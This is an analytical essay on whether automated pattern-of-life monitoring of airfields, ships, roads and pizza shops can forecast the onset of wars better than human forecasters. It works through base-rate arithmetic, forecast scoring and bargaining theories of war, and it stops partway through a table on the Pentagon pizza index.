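# Can automated pattern-of-life analysis forecast the onset of conflict better than human forecasters?

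## What pattern-of-life analysis is and what forecasting an attack requires

Pattern-of-life analysis means recording the normal activity of a place, a unit or a person and flagging departures from it. The record might cover flights into an air base, ships passing through a strait or the daily movements of one suspected insurgent. Soldiers first used the method in its modern form to find individuals. Governments, satellite companies and hobbyists now apply it to whole armed forces, on the theory that a military preparing to attack has to move fuel, aircraft and people in unusual ways.

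If the theory holds, software that monitors enough airfields, ports and roads might warn of a war before any person does. The human forecasters to compare it with are regional specialists, amateurs with good forecasting records, and traders in markets that pay out if a war begins. A fair comparison requires care in defining what each is predicting and how to score the predictions.

### From the stakeout to the airfield

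US forces worked out much of the method in Iraq and Afghanistan. *Employing ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), by Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell (2008), draws on the experience of special operations task forces there between 2004 and 2007. It describes the insurgents as a "low-contrast" enemy that hid among civilians. To find them, the task forces used aircraft to keep cameras and other sensors on a suspected house or person around the clock, an approach they called the Unblinking Eye. Analysts who watched for long enough came to know a target's gait, clothes, companions and parking habits, and noticed anything unusual. The hunt for Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, took more than 600 hours of surveillance before a US airstrike killed him in 2006.

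The cameras had too narrow a view to search a city, so analysts needed an informer or an intercepted call to know where to start. They kept the pattern largely in their heads.

Activity-based intelligence was an attempt to turn this craft into a general method as sensors multiplied and analysts fell behind. In the Pentagon's definition, paraphrased from *Activity-Based Intelligence* (Atwood, 2015), analysts pool many kinds of intelligence about activities and transactions to identify unknown people and objects, map the links between them, and decide where to look next. Under the method's four working rules, analysts tag every record with a place and time on arrival, merge the sources before specialists analyse each one separately, favour no source over another, and keep old data because a record may make sense only later.

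Atwood illustrates the rules with the Syrian government's chemical attack of 21 August 2013. The White House said afterwards that US agencies had collected signs of preparation during the three days before the attack. Atwood suggests, as a hypothetical, that merging the data might have revealed the pattern in time. Hindsight makes this seem more plausible than it is, because an analyst who knows the date of an attack also knows which records to pull out.

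### The steps, with tankers as the example

The method also applies to conventional forces, such as tanker aircraft, which refuel other aircraft in flight. Long-range bombing depends on tankers, and a large operation would need more than 25 of them, according to a 2023 study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, cited in The National (2025).

Pattern-of-life analysis starts with collecting data. The satellite company Planet sells a product called *Aircraft Detection*, which automatically counts parked aircraft in near-daily images of the world's airfields. Planet says the software detects aircraft at least 25 metres long or wide, which includes tankers but not fighters.

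Next the system learns the normal level. Suppose a base averages six tankers on the ground, with a standard deviation (the count's typical distance from the average) of two. The score for any day is the count minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so a count of sixteen scores (16 − 6) / 2 = 5. If the operator has set the threshold at 3, any count above twelve raises a flag. A lower threshold would flag smaller build-ups, but also more training exercises.

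The normal level of activity can change. Axios' *U.S. sending dozens of refueling planes to Israel as Iran escalation looms* (2026) reported in July that dozens of US refueling planes had been at Ben Gurion airport, near Tel Aviv, for months. Software that keeps updating its baseline would eventually classify them as normal. Software with a fixed baseline would flag the airport every day, which would be no more useful.

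Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger (2025), in *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity*, ran the same steps on real data. They took public orbital records for 2,544 Russian objects in space, excluding debris, and trained a separate model for each object. Each record describes an orbit in six numbers. The model, an autoencoder, compresses the six numbers into five and tries to rebuild the originals. It does this well for orbits like those in its training data and badly for unusual ones, so the rebuilding error serves as the anomaly score. The best version used four years of data, ending in August 2021, and a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations. It flagged a record if the error on any one of the six numbers exceeded the threshold.

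The models flagged 0.19% of records (1,634 of 842,269) between late February and August 2021, and 3.01% (26,536 of 880,546) in the six months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022.

The fifteenfold jump in the share of flagged records is weak evidence of a warning, because the quieter half-year lies inside the training period and models nearly always do better on data they have already seen. The share kept climbing, to 27.83% over the two years after the invasion, which could reflect a space force at war or an outdated baseline. Testing the model on a half-year that did not end in an invasion would help to separate these explanations, but Kurtenbach and colleagues leave further cases, including military exercises, to future work. They also traced one odd cluster before the invasion mainly to a small educational satellite from a university in Samara.

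Because single anomalies are so ambiguous, most designs combine sources before issuing an alert. In Raven Sentry, a warning system that US forces used in Afghanistan, it usually took several anomalies together to cross the alert threshold (Spahr 2024, *Raven Sentry*).

A person has to do the last step, which is working out what an unusual pattern means. On the evening of 15 June 2025, two days into Israel's air war on Iran, public flight trackers showed at least 28 US tankers heading east over the Atlantic. The War Zone's *Armada Of USAF Tankers Just Deployed East Over Atlantic Spurring Speculation* (2025) noted that tankers often fly that way, but rarely so many at once. It ruled out an exercise in Norway as too small to need them, and added that a US aircraft carrier was also moving towards the Middle East. Four explanations remained: refuelling Israeli jets, joining the bombing, keeping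 the Strait of Hormuz open, or building an air bridge for forces still to come.

### What each source can see

Optical satellites give the clearest pictures, and some companies photograph the same place many times a day. BlackSky's satellites do so up to fifteen times between dawn and dusk, according to Photonics Focus' *Satellite warriors*. Optical satellites can't see through cloud or in the dark. Radar satellites can, but untrained people struggle to read their images. Thermal sensors can also show whether a plant is running. For example, a thermal image can show that only three of the eight blast furnaces visible in an optical image are lit.

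Aircraft transponders broadcast position, altitude and identity to anyone with a receiver. *DAE* (2021), a technical paper on anomalies in air traffic, classes the technology as "cooperative", meaning that it works only if the aircraft carries a transponder and uses it. Military crews can choose not to broadcast, and Flightradar24's *Following the fuel* says that when military aircraft do show up, "It's because they want to." The transponder feed had given a true sign on 15 June 2025, but it gave a false one on 21 June, when thousands of people followed US tankers flying west from Missouri, apparently with B-2 stealth bombers, while seven B-2s flew east to bomb Iran. *Following the fuel* reports that the bombers never appeared on Flightradar24's network.

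Ships carry a similar device, the automatic identification system (AIS), and analysts often treat a gap in its signal as suspicious. *Machine Learning-Assisted Anomaly Detection in Maritime Navigation Using AIS Data* (2020) distinguishes deliberate silence from gaps caused by weak reception or loss of power. Photonics Focus describes how Ollie Ballinger of University College London compares radar images with transponder positions to find vessels that are present but not transmitting.

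Phones are the last main source, mostly through map services that turn their movements into traffic reports. On the night of the 2022 invasion, Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher at the Middlebury Institute in California, was watching Google Maps with his colleagues. At about 3:30 a.m. they saw congestion on the Russian road from Belgorod to the Ukrainian border, exactly where radar images had shown an armoured column. Lewis told Photonics Focus that a random traffic jam in Russia would have meant nothing without the earlier images.

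### Why a build-up is not a decision

All of these sources record what a force could do and how soon. An attack also requires someone to order it, and that person may not have decided yet. In *Open Sources for the Information Age*, Davitch (2017) borrows a distinction between puzzles, which a missing piece of information would solve, and mysteries, which no amount of collection can settle. He thinks vague signs of coming hostilities mostly resemble mysteries, but he still expects open sources to give the first sign of hostile intent in many future conflicts.

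Events in mid-January 2026 were a hard test for forecasting an attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a US destroyer had entered the Persian Gulf, ships and planes were moving, and the US had advised personnel to leave its al-Udeid base in Qatar. President Trump's advisers expected him to order strikes on Iran, but he did not. Daily Sabah's *Trump shelved Iran attack after ally warnings, diplomatic breakthrough* (2026) quotes an official who told Axios it had been "really close", and lists diplomacy, allies' objections and logistical constraints among the reasons.

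The build-up continued, and shortly before US and Israeli strikes on Iran began on 28 February, Responsible Statecraft's *Military tankers for Iran attack deploying near Iraq War levels* counted at least 108 tanker aircraft in or near the region, compared with about 149 of the main type in the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq War. The number later passed 160, according to Yeni Şafak's *Over 160 US tanker aircraft deployed in campaign against Iran*.

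So the size of a build-up is informative. A country without enough tankers in range cannot mount a long air campaign, so an analyst who sees none can lower the odds of one with some confidence (though less after the B-2 flight). Seeing enough tankers is much weaker evidence that a campaign is coming, because a count of parked aircraft cannot show whether a leader will change his mind. Trump called off a major strike on 18 May, but US strikes had resumed by 27 May. On 11 June he threatened heavy attacks and cancelled them a few hours later, according to PBS's *Trump frequently announces he's halting strikes in Iran but they keep happening*.

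### Four kinds of forecaster

Systems that monitor movement are one of several automated approaches, and they differ from the others in their inputs and outputs.

| Forecaster | Works from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Movement-watching system | Satellite images, transponder signals, traffic data | An alert that activity at a place is unusual |
| Statistical conflict model | Records of past violence, with data on politics, economies and population | A probability, or an expected number of deaths, for a country or district |
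| Language-model forecaster | Text, usually news | A probability for a written question |
| People | Expertise, news, sometimes secret reports | A verbal judgement, a probability or a market price |

The human row covers several groups that perform differently. Regional experts know one country or army well. Superforecasters are people chosen for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, and few specialise in war. Crowd forecasts average many individual estimates. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays one dollar and sells for 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%.

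Converting an alert into a probability requires knowing how often alerts of that size preceded attacks in the past, and wars are rare enough that the record is thin. Pattern-of-life analysis also overlaps with other forecasting methods, since traders follow tanker flights and language models read news stories about them. If people forecast better than movement-watching systems, it may be partly because they use information from those systems.

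### What counts as onset

Conflict onset here means the start of organised armed violence between given parties after a period without it. Each study has to set a threshold for what counts. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish university project whose records many researchers use, classifies violence as an armed conflict once it causes 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year, and as a war at 1,000. An air raid that destroys a laboratory and kills nobody would not meet either threshold, but a prediction market might pay out on it within hours.

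The useful signals also depend on the type of conflict being forecast. A large army masses visibly for weeks before it invades. A civil war can begin with the low-contrast fighters whom Flynn and colleagues found hard to see, which leaves little to count in satellite images.

A definition of onset also has to specify who is fighting whom, and since when. The tanker movements of June 2025 came about six days before the first US strikes on Iran, but two days after the Israel–Iran war began. Russian soldiers had been in eastern Ukraine since 2014, so a study that requires prior peace between the two countries might leave out the 2022 invasion. The 2026 strikes on Iran are one onset or several, depending on whether each resumption counts. Counting more onsets raises the base rate (how often the event happens in comparable cases), and the same forecaster can look skilled under one definition and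 unskilled under another.

### How to mark a forecast

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the attack comes and 0.64 if it does not, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The score can mislead when events are rare. If an attack comes in one month out of a hundred, a forecaster who says 0% every month averages 0.01, which is close to perfect, despite never warning of an attack.

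Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the attacks that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 20% likely, about one in five takes place.

Two measures suit alerts better. Precision is the share of warnings that prove right. If a system issues ten warnings and attacks follow four of them, its precision is 40%. The other six are false alarms, meaning that no attack followed within the stated period. Extending that period from a week to a year would turn some of them into successes, so a precision figure is nearly meaningless without a stated period. Recall is the share of attacks that were preceded by a warning. If there were five attacks in all and the system caught four, its recall is 80%. Lowering the alert threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision.

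Lead time is the gap between a warning and the event, and was about six days for the June 2025 tankers. It also affects accuracy, because an event is easier to forecast the night before than six months ahead.

"Better" can therefore mean more accurate or earlier, but vendors often mean broader or cheaper. An analyst at the satellite-data company Orbital Insight told Defense One (2021) that human analysts have time only for the top-tier targets, while the company tracked around 8,100 airfields. Planet makes a similar argument about the cost of examining images by hand. Both companies have products to sell, but the point about coverage is fair. A system can forecast events in Iran less accurately than an Iran specialist and still be useful for the thousands of airfields that no specialist looks at. A test limited to famous crises would not measure that advantage.

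## Base rates, secrecy and the theoretical limits of warning

Attacks are rare, and the people who plan them try to mislead others. Rarity limits forecasts from satellite systems and regional experts in the same way, and the limit can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Scholars disagree about the effect of secrecy, and some have argued that no outsider can tell which crises will end in war.

### How rare wars are

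Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) records eight active conflicts between states in 2025, using the data programme's threshold of 25 deaths. That is the most in any year since the data begin in 1946, up from four in 2024 and two in 2023. According to the list in OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026), they involved thirteen countries, about one in fifteen of the UN's 193 members.

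The rate per pair of countries is far lower. The 193 members make 18,528 pairs. Between four and seven of the eight conflicts were not active in 2024, since only four conflicts were active that year and the war between Russia and Ukraine was one of them. So even in the record year, between one pair in 2,600 and one pair in 4,600 began fighting. Most pairs, such as Bolivia and Laos, have neither the means nor a reason to fight, and the base rate is much higher among the pairs that remain when analysts leave them out.

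The base rate also changes. A forecaster who treated 2023 as typical would have expected a quarter as many interstate conflicts as were active in 2025.

Uppsala University counted 65 active conflicts involving at least one government in 2025. In 57 of them a government faced a rebel or other armed group, and many of those had been going on for years. Onsets are much less common. Researchers usually measure them by country-year, meaning one country observed for one year. Datasets of civil wars since 1945 typically record an onset in 1% to 2% of country-years, which would mean two to four a year across today's countries. The figure depends on what counts as new. Our World in Data, which charts the Uppsala records, treats a conflict as new only in the year it first starts, so a system that correctly warned of a war resuming after a long truce would get no credit.

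### What rarity does to an alarm

Suppose an automated system monitors one tense pair of countries, and an attack comes once in 500 weeks, or about once in ten years. In the week before an attack the system raises an alert 90% of the time. In a quiet week it raises one 5% of the time. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an attack follows an alert:

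(0.9 × 0.002) / (0.9 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.998) = 0.0018 / 0.0517 ≈ 3.5%

The system raises about 28 false alarms for every true one. Over the ten years it raises roughly 26 alerts, at most one of which is correct.

If a crisis has begun and the chance of an attack in any given week is 10%, about two in three of the system's alarms will be correct at the same error rates (0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045) ≈ 67%).

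| Chance of an attack in a given week | Share of alerts that are right | False alarms per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| Average pair of countries, at the higher estimate for 2025 (about 1 in 138,000) | 0.01% | 7,600 |
| 1 in 500 | 3.5% | 28 |
| 1 in 50 | 27% | 2.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 0.5 |

An alert from this system multiplies the odds of an attack by 18 (the 90% detection rate divided by the 5% false-alarm rate), whatever the odds were before. The odds are 1 to 499 in an ordinary week and 1 to 9 in a crisis, which is about 55 times higher. Recognising that a crisis has begun therefore adds more information than the alert does, and may be most of the skill in forecasting an attack.

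Low base rates affect any comparison between automated systems and human forecasters. People write tournament questions or open prediction markets about an attack because it already seems possible, so everyone who answers starts with a probability close to that of a crisis. A test made only of such questions leaves out the harder step of noticing where an attack has become possible, which a system monitoring thousands of quiet airfields has to do.

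Ten per cent a week is also high, even for a crisis. Someone who was certain of an attack within ten weeks, but had no idea which week, would give the first week a ten per cent chance. Since many crises end without an attack, the 1-in-50 row may be more realistic.

Engineers could instead try to reduce false alarms. For half the alerts to be right in ordinary times, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% of quiet weeks to about 0.18%, or one false alarm about every eleven years. Checking a rate that low would take decades of records, during which the air force under observation would change its aircraft, bases and habits.

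### Watching many indicators at once

Real systems track many indicators, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If a system follows 20 independent indicators and each gives a false alarm in 5% of quiet weeks, at least one will do so in about 64% of quiet weeks (1 − 0.95^20).

Monitoring more places has the same effect. In the tanker example, a count more than three standard deviations above average raised a flag. If the daily counts follow a bell curve, that happens by chance on about 0.135% of days. Across the 8,100 airfields that Orbital Insight tracked, the same threshold would produce about eleven false alarms a day.

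Requiring several indicators to agree, as Raven Sentry usually did, reduces false alarms. If an alert needs at least four of the 20, false alarms fall to 1.6% of quiet weeks. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows that this remedy can mislead when the list of indicators is long. Its example is a system that checks each person in a city for 1,000 suspicious attributes, each of which an innocent person matches 0.5% of the time, and flags anyone who matches 15 or more. An innocent person's chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10^35. The chance of matching any 15 or more of the 1,000 is about 1 in 4,400, so in a city of a million innocent people the system flags about 226. The same calculation applies to ships or military vehicles.

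The 1.6% figure also depends on the indicators being independent, and military indicators rarely are. A large exercise increases tanker flights, fuel deliveries and late-night work at headquarters together. Suppose the 20 indicators fall into four groups of five, and the five in each group always fire together. Any group that fires then looks like five indicators confirming one another and triggers the four-indicator rule, so the rule gives a false alarm in 18.5% of quiet weeks instead of 1.6%. Pollanen treats this kind of correlation as reducing the effective number of indicators.

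Agreement between sources is most informative when they go wrong for different reasons. The radar images and traffic reports that Jeffrey Lewis combined in February 2022 were a good pair because ordinary congestion can look like military movement in traffic reports, but it does not make an armoured column appear in a radar image.

### When a weak warning is worth acting on

Whether 28 false alarms per true one is too many depends on the cost of acting on an alarm and the loss that acting would prevent. The usual rule is to act when the probability of the event is greater than the cost divided by the loss.

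Suppose dispersing an air force's planes for a week costs 1 unit, and an attack that catches them parked together costs 50. Dispersing is then worthwhile when the chance of attack that week exceeds 1/50, or 2%, so an alert that is right 3.5% of the time is worth acting on. Over the 500 weeks, dispersing at each alert costs about 26 units, plus an expected 5 for the 10% chance of missing the attack. Ignoring every alert costs 50. If the loss from surprise were only 20 units, the threshold would be 5%, and ignoring the alerts would be better (20 units against 28).

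The rule favours cheap measures taken early. *Catching the trigger including automated event data in interstate conflict prediction*, a study of forecasting wars between states, cites the OECD as saying that acting early can greatly reduce the cost of responding later. A government can also set a separate threshold for each measure. Advising personnel to leave the al-Udeid base, as the US did in January 2026, is sensible at fairly low odds of conflict. Calling up reservists requires higher odds, and striking first much higher ones.

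*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses the Pearl Harbor attack and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue against plans that depend on unambiguous warning. Under the rule, a planner who waits for certainty has set the threshold near 100%, which is reasonable only if acting would do almost as much harm as being surprised.

The simple version of the rule leaves out two risks. Repeated false alarms may make people slower to respond, and a visible response may look like preparation for an attack and provoke one.

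### Measuring skill against a baseline

The rarity of conflict onsets also distorts scoring, because a forecaster who never warns can earn a near-perfect Brier score. In the 500-week example that score is 0.0020, and forecasting the base rate of 0.2% every week earns almost the same.

The automated system described above catches 90% of attacks. If it converted its alerts into correct probabilities (3.5% after an alert and 0.02% otherwise), its Brier score would be 0.0019. For a fair comparison, researchers use a skill score, which is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by a baseline's score. Against a baseline that always forecasts the base rate, the system's skill is about 3%. In the crisis, where the base rate is 10%, the same system has a skill of 56%. Readers can therefore learn very little from a forecaster's Brier score unless they also have a baseline and the base rate of the questions.

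A system that treated every alert as certain would have a Brier score of about 0.05 over the 500 weeks, 25 times worse than that of the forecaster who never warns.

According to *The geometry of conflict* (2026), a paper on predicting conflict deaths, a general model optimised to reduce error is unlikely to predict an onset, because the reward for a correct prediction is too small relative to the risk of being wrong. Such a model can score well on average by forecasting that quiet places will stay quiet and that existing wars will continue. The paper suggests a separate measure that rewards correctly predicting onsets in quiet areas.

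### Reasons to bluff and reasons to hide

Governments also control much of what outsiders see, and better sensors and scoring would not remove that difficulty. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explained why governments mislead each other. He started by asking why two rational governments would fight when war destroys things both sides value, so both should prefer a settlement. Suppose they dispute something worth $100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting costs each of them $20. War is then worth $30 to each side on average, so any split that gives each of them more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

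Fearon argues that states fight anyway mainly because their leaders have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and reasons to misrepresent it. A government that would give in has reason to claim that it would not, so its opponent discounts what it says. In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect.

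To make a threat believable, a government has to do something that a bluffer would be unwilling to do. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and supporting forces abroad. Pattern-of-life systems count this sort of activity, so a government that hopes to win concessions without fighting may send the same tankers as one that has decided to attack.

That undermines the crisis calculation's assumption that the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. At that rate, two in three alarms would be correct. If threats and shows of force raised the rate to 30%, only one in four would be correct, even with the same 10% chance of attack each week.

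Some governments have reason to look weaker or calmer than they are. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought their forces would almost certainly beat Japan's. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances of winning at about even, provided it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Telling Russia this might have won concessions, but the Russians had no reason to believe an announcement alone, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. Anyone who relied on what Russia and most European observers knew would have underestimated the chance of an attack.

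### Is war in the error term?

*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) applies Fearon's argument to forecasting. If both governments can see something that makes war more likely, such as a shift in the military balance, they can adjust their offers to account for it. The remaining causes of war are therefore things they cannot see in advance. The title refers to the error term in a statistical model, which is the part of an outcome that the variables do not explain. Gartzke compares the situation to a stock market, where prices already reflect what investors know and only surprises move them.

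He thought outsiders could identify states with no quarrel or with little or no army, and could perhaps anticipate crises. But he expected forecasts of which crises become wars to be "little better than the naive predictions of random chance".

*Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke, 2003) corrected an error in part of the argument. In Gartzke's example, country A demands a share of the $100 without knowing how much a war would cost country B, and B either accepts or fights. B's cost is equally likely to be any amount from zero to a maximum, C. Gartzke had calculated that war follows half the time, but A also pays for a war, so it should demand less. If fighting costs A $20, the corrected chance of war is 1/2 − 10/C. When C is $50, A does best to demand $65, and war follows 30% of the time.

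The correction matters for forecasting because it makes the chance of war depend on something an outsider might estimate. With C still at $50, a country that would lose nothing by fighting runs a 50% risk of war, and one that would lose $40 runs a 10% risk. Coletta and Gartzke doubted that researchers could measure such costs well enough to test the model cleanly, but a forecaster can succeed with rougher estimates than a test requires.

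Another objection is that the argument assumes rational leaders. Gartzke accepts that leaders who misjudge opponents in consistent ways would need a different explanation, and an outsider could learn to spot consistent mistakes. The argument also applies mainly to wars that come from private information. Fearon described another kind, in which a declining country attacks because a rising rival cannot credibly promise to show restraint later. Outsiders can often measure that kind of shift in power. Gartzke calls such wars relatively rare but acknowledges that this is an assertion. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive one. If Taylor was right, many wars have a visible cause, though their timing may still surprise people.

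The most practical objection to Gartzke's argument concerns timing. He concedes that prediction may be possible for someone who knows what governments are hiding. There may be nothing to find before a leader decides, but once the order goes out, thousands of people have to act on it, and their movements on roads and runways start to reveal the private information. The argument therefore limits a forecast made six months ahead much more than one made six hours ahead.

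### What past violence can and cannot predict

A low success rate alone cannot show whether wars are unpredictable or models are poor. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) compared models of conflict between states and found that the best one predicted about 7% of the conflicts that occurred. That model used only the record of past conflicts, and adding other variables usually made the predictions worse. According to the paper, conflict may be so noisy that 7% is near the limit for the available data, as Gartzke's theory would predict, or researchers may have missed a major cause. Thomas Chadefaux, a political scientist at Trinity College Dublin, has urged the field to separate these two kinds of failure, according to the review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025).

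His later work suggests that most predictable variation comes from the recent past. In *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) forecast monthly deaths from organised violence in about 50 countries, one month ahead. They trained one model only on each country's recent deaths, a second on those deaths plus national income, population, type of government and ethnic make-up, and a third only on that background information. They tested the models on 2018 to 2024, retraining them every year on the data available by then.

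Adding the background information to the death counts cut the average error by 0.2%, which was not statistically significant. The model without recent deaths had a 30% higher error. Forecasts three and six months ahead gave similar results. The researchers think this is because violence mostly leads to more violence, through retaliation, repression and the time armed groups need to regroup, while income and institutions change too slowly to help predict what will happen next month.

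The result is good evidence about wars in progress, but much weaker evidence about onset. The test included only countries with at least 50 months with deaths, which excluded peaceful ones. A model that relies on past violence has nothing to learn from where there has been none, and Chadefaux and Schincariol say that it is weakest there. Across their full sample, more than 85% of country-months had no deaths. Since quiet months usually follow quiet months, a model can be right nearly all the time and still miss every new war.

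Chadefaux and Schincariol extend their doubts to satellite images, news and social media, but did not test any of them. Their main objection to satellite data is that it tends to cover slow changes, such as climate, land use and night-time lights. That doesn't apply to tanker counts, which can double in a day. Whether such counts improve a forecast still has to be tested, and Chadefaux and Schincariol sensibly require a new source to beat a forecast made from past violence alone. Background data may be just as weak for other tasks. In *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction*, Kushwaha, Oh and colleagues (2025) found that sorting African conflicts into types by geography, economy and population did not help to predict their size.

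### Warnings that leaders dismiss, and warnings that cancel the attack

Richard Betts, an American scholar of intelligence, argued in a 1978 article subtitled "Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable" that the major failures of attack warning came mainly from the psychology of leaders. Analysts had usually found the relevant data, but leaders often dismissed correct estimates. He thought the standard reforms, such as assigning analysts to argue the opposite case or planning for the worst case, were either impractical or likely to create new problems. Always assuming the worst, for example, catches more attacks but produces more false alarms, just as lowering an alert threshold does.

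Betts's argument is more about how forecasts are used than how accurate they are. An automated forecaster could be more accurate than every human analyst and still make no difference if the leader who received its probability distrusted it. A probability of 27% also would not settle an argument between advisers who had already chosen sides.

Some evidence suggests that warning failures look more common than they are. The introduction to Betts's episode of the US Army War College's War Room podcast notes that successes, such as foiled attacks, are far more numerous but get less attention. Collections of famous surprises therefore exaggerate how often warning fails, and they don't count false alarms.

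A warning can also prevent the attack it predicts. Suppose an intelligence service issues ten public warnings, all based on real plans, and four of the attackers call off their operations because they have lost surprise. If the cancellations count as errors, the service's precision is 60%, although it was right about the plan every time. It would then rank below a service that kept its warnings secret and let the attacks happen.

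A forecaster who was simply wrong can also claim that an attack was planned and then called off. Telling the cases apart requires evidence from the attacker's side, such as captured documents or later testimony, which may take years to appear. A forecaster who gave a 70% chance of a US strike on Iran in mid-January 2026 scored badly when Trump held back, but may have read the preparations correctly. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to sorting warnings into plain successes and failures, and cases like this support the objection. Comparing forecasters still requires recording whether the attack happened, however. The fairest remedy is probably to give them all the same questions, so that a cancelled attack lowers the score of everyone who expected it.

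Exposing a planned attack does not always deter it. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, US intelligence agencies identified the likely invasion and its timing, and the government made much of the intelligence public. According to The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, the CIA director also flew to Moscow to deliver the warning in person. The Cipher Brief adds that the policy response did not match the urgency of the warning, as Betts would have expected.

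Governments and armed groups may also adapt to forecasting. Chadefaux and Schincariol warn that rebels could move to avoid detection once they know that someone is forecasting their attacks, and that states could use force early to head off predicted unrest. They argue that forecasts based on past violence are harder to manipulate, since deaths are difficult to hide. Movement data is much easier to manipulate, as the westbound US tankers of 21 June 2025 showed. A system trained on past build-ups could lose accuracy as soon as military planners understood what it measured.

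### What an attacker cannot hide

Larger military operations are harder to conceal. A few bombers can evade public flight trackers, but an army that means to occupy a country needs columns of vehicles, fuel, hospitals and weeks to assemble. Pattern-of-life analysis is therefore best suited to large operations and least suited to small raids.

Attackers can keep some details secret even in large operations. The CIA's *Strategic Warning* points to many attacks in which the defender expected an assault but misjudged its timing, strength or location, with the Normandy landings of 1944 as its chief example. Germany fully expected an invasion and potentially had hours of warning that a huge force was approaching, but deception still helped the Allies achieve surprise. Hiding the date is often enough to prevent a confident forecast, because most forecasting questions have a deadline. An analyst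 who is certain that an invasion will come within ten weeks, but has no idea when, can justify only a 30% probability that it will come within the first three weeks.

Partial knowledge of this kind can still be useful. Suppose that half of all crises carry a 10% chance of war and the other half carry 50%, as in the corrected version of Gartzke's example. A forecaster who can't tell them apart predicts 30% every time and gets an average Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster who can tell them apart scores 0.17, an improvement of 19%, but still can't say how any single crisis will end. A planner who acts whenever the chance of war exceeds 25% would prepare in every crisis if advised by the first forecaster, but only in the 50% crises if advised by the second. Half of the preparations made on the second forecaster's advice would still turn out to be unnecessary.

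## Tests of activity indicators against past military operations

The 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate in the calculations above were hypothetical, and measured rates for real activity indicators are scarce. Researchers studying air and sea traffic were trying to recognise unusual movement, not to find out whether an attack followed, and Kurtenbach and colleagues looked at a single invasion. One of the few tests against operations chosen in advance concerns pizza shops near the Pentagon.

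### The Pentagon pizza index

In August 1990 Frank Meeks, who owned dozens of Domino's shops around Washington, noticed that the CIA had ordered a record 21 pizzas in one night. Iraq invaded Kuwait the next day. This led to the theory that staff work late before a crisis or an operation, making nearby pizza shops busier than normal. Watching for this is a small version of pattern-of-life analysis. Since August 2024 an anonymous account on X, the Pentagon Pizza Report, has posted when the shops seem unusually busy.

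The theory that busy pizza shops predicted US airstrikes on Iran relies on Google's "popular times" data. Washingtonian's *Did Busy Pizza Shops Really Predict US Airstrikes on Iran?* explains that Google counts the phones inside a virtual boundary around each shop, using only people who have agreed to share their location, and compares the count with a normal day. The data therefore measure visitors rather than orders, so a driver collecting twenty pizzas for the Pentagon counts the same as a student buying a slice. Ryan Fedasiuk, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told the magazine, "I wouldn't say it's reliable", though he thought it could be one indicator among many. The Defense Department has rejected the theory, saying the Pentagon has plenty of food inside.

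After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, a blogger tested the theory on past data. Before looking at any posts, the blogger chose three US operations: the campaign against the Houthis in Yemen that began in March 2025, the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites that June, and the Maduro raid. A script then recovered 648 usable posts from the account's history. That history had a long gap that ended only in June 2025, so the test could not include the Yemen campaign.

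The blogger used Freddie's Beach Bar, a gay bar near the Pentagon that the account began reporting on in June 2025, as a control. A warm evening or a local festival should fill both the bar and the pizza shops, but late work at the Pentagon should fill only the pizza shops. The blogger built two slightly different indices of the gap between pizza activity and bar activity, and looked for a rise before each operation. Neither index rose before the strikes on Iran or the capture of Maduro, and the capture came at a low point. The number of posts jumped before the Iran strikes, but the blogger attributed this to the account resuming after its long silence.

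Two operations are a very small sample. An indicator that gave a correct signal before half of all operations would miss two in a row a quarter of the time, while one that worked nine times in ten would do so only once in a hundred. The result is therefore evidence against a reliable pizza signal, but it provides little evidence about a weak one.

The larger problem is that somebody chose when to post. The posts average about one a day over the account's life, with months missing, and omit most of the evenings on which nothing looked odd. An index built on so few readings could miss a surge lasting an hour or two. Nor can anyone calculate a false-alarm rate from the posts without knowing how many ordinary evenings there were and how busy the shops were on each.

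The bar is also a doubtful control. The account's operator treats an empty bar as a second sign that Pentagon staff are working late, while the blogger assumes their work doesn't affect the bar. Either way, the gap should widen before an operation, so this disagreement does not invalidate the test. But The New Arab's *What is the Pentagon Pizza Meter* (2025) reports that the bar was unusually full on the Tuesday evening in June 2025 when the US National Security Council met to discuss joining the war on Iran, the opposite of what the operator would expect.

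### The celebrated posts and the clock

The press has credited the account with several successes, but the times of the posts and attacks support only one of the three best-known cases.

| Evening of the post | Time of the post (Washington) | Time of the attack (Washington) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
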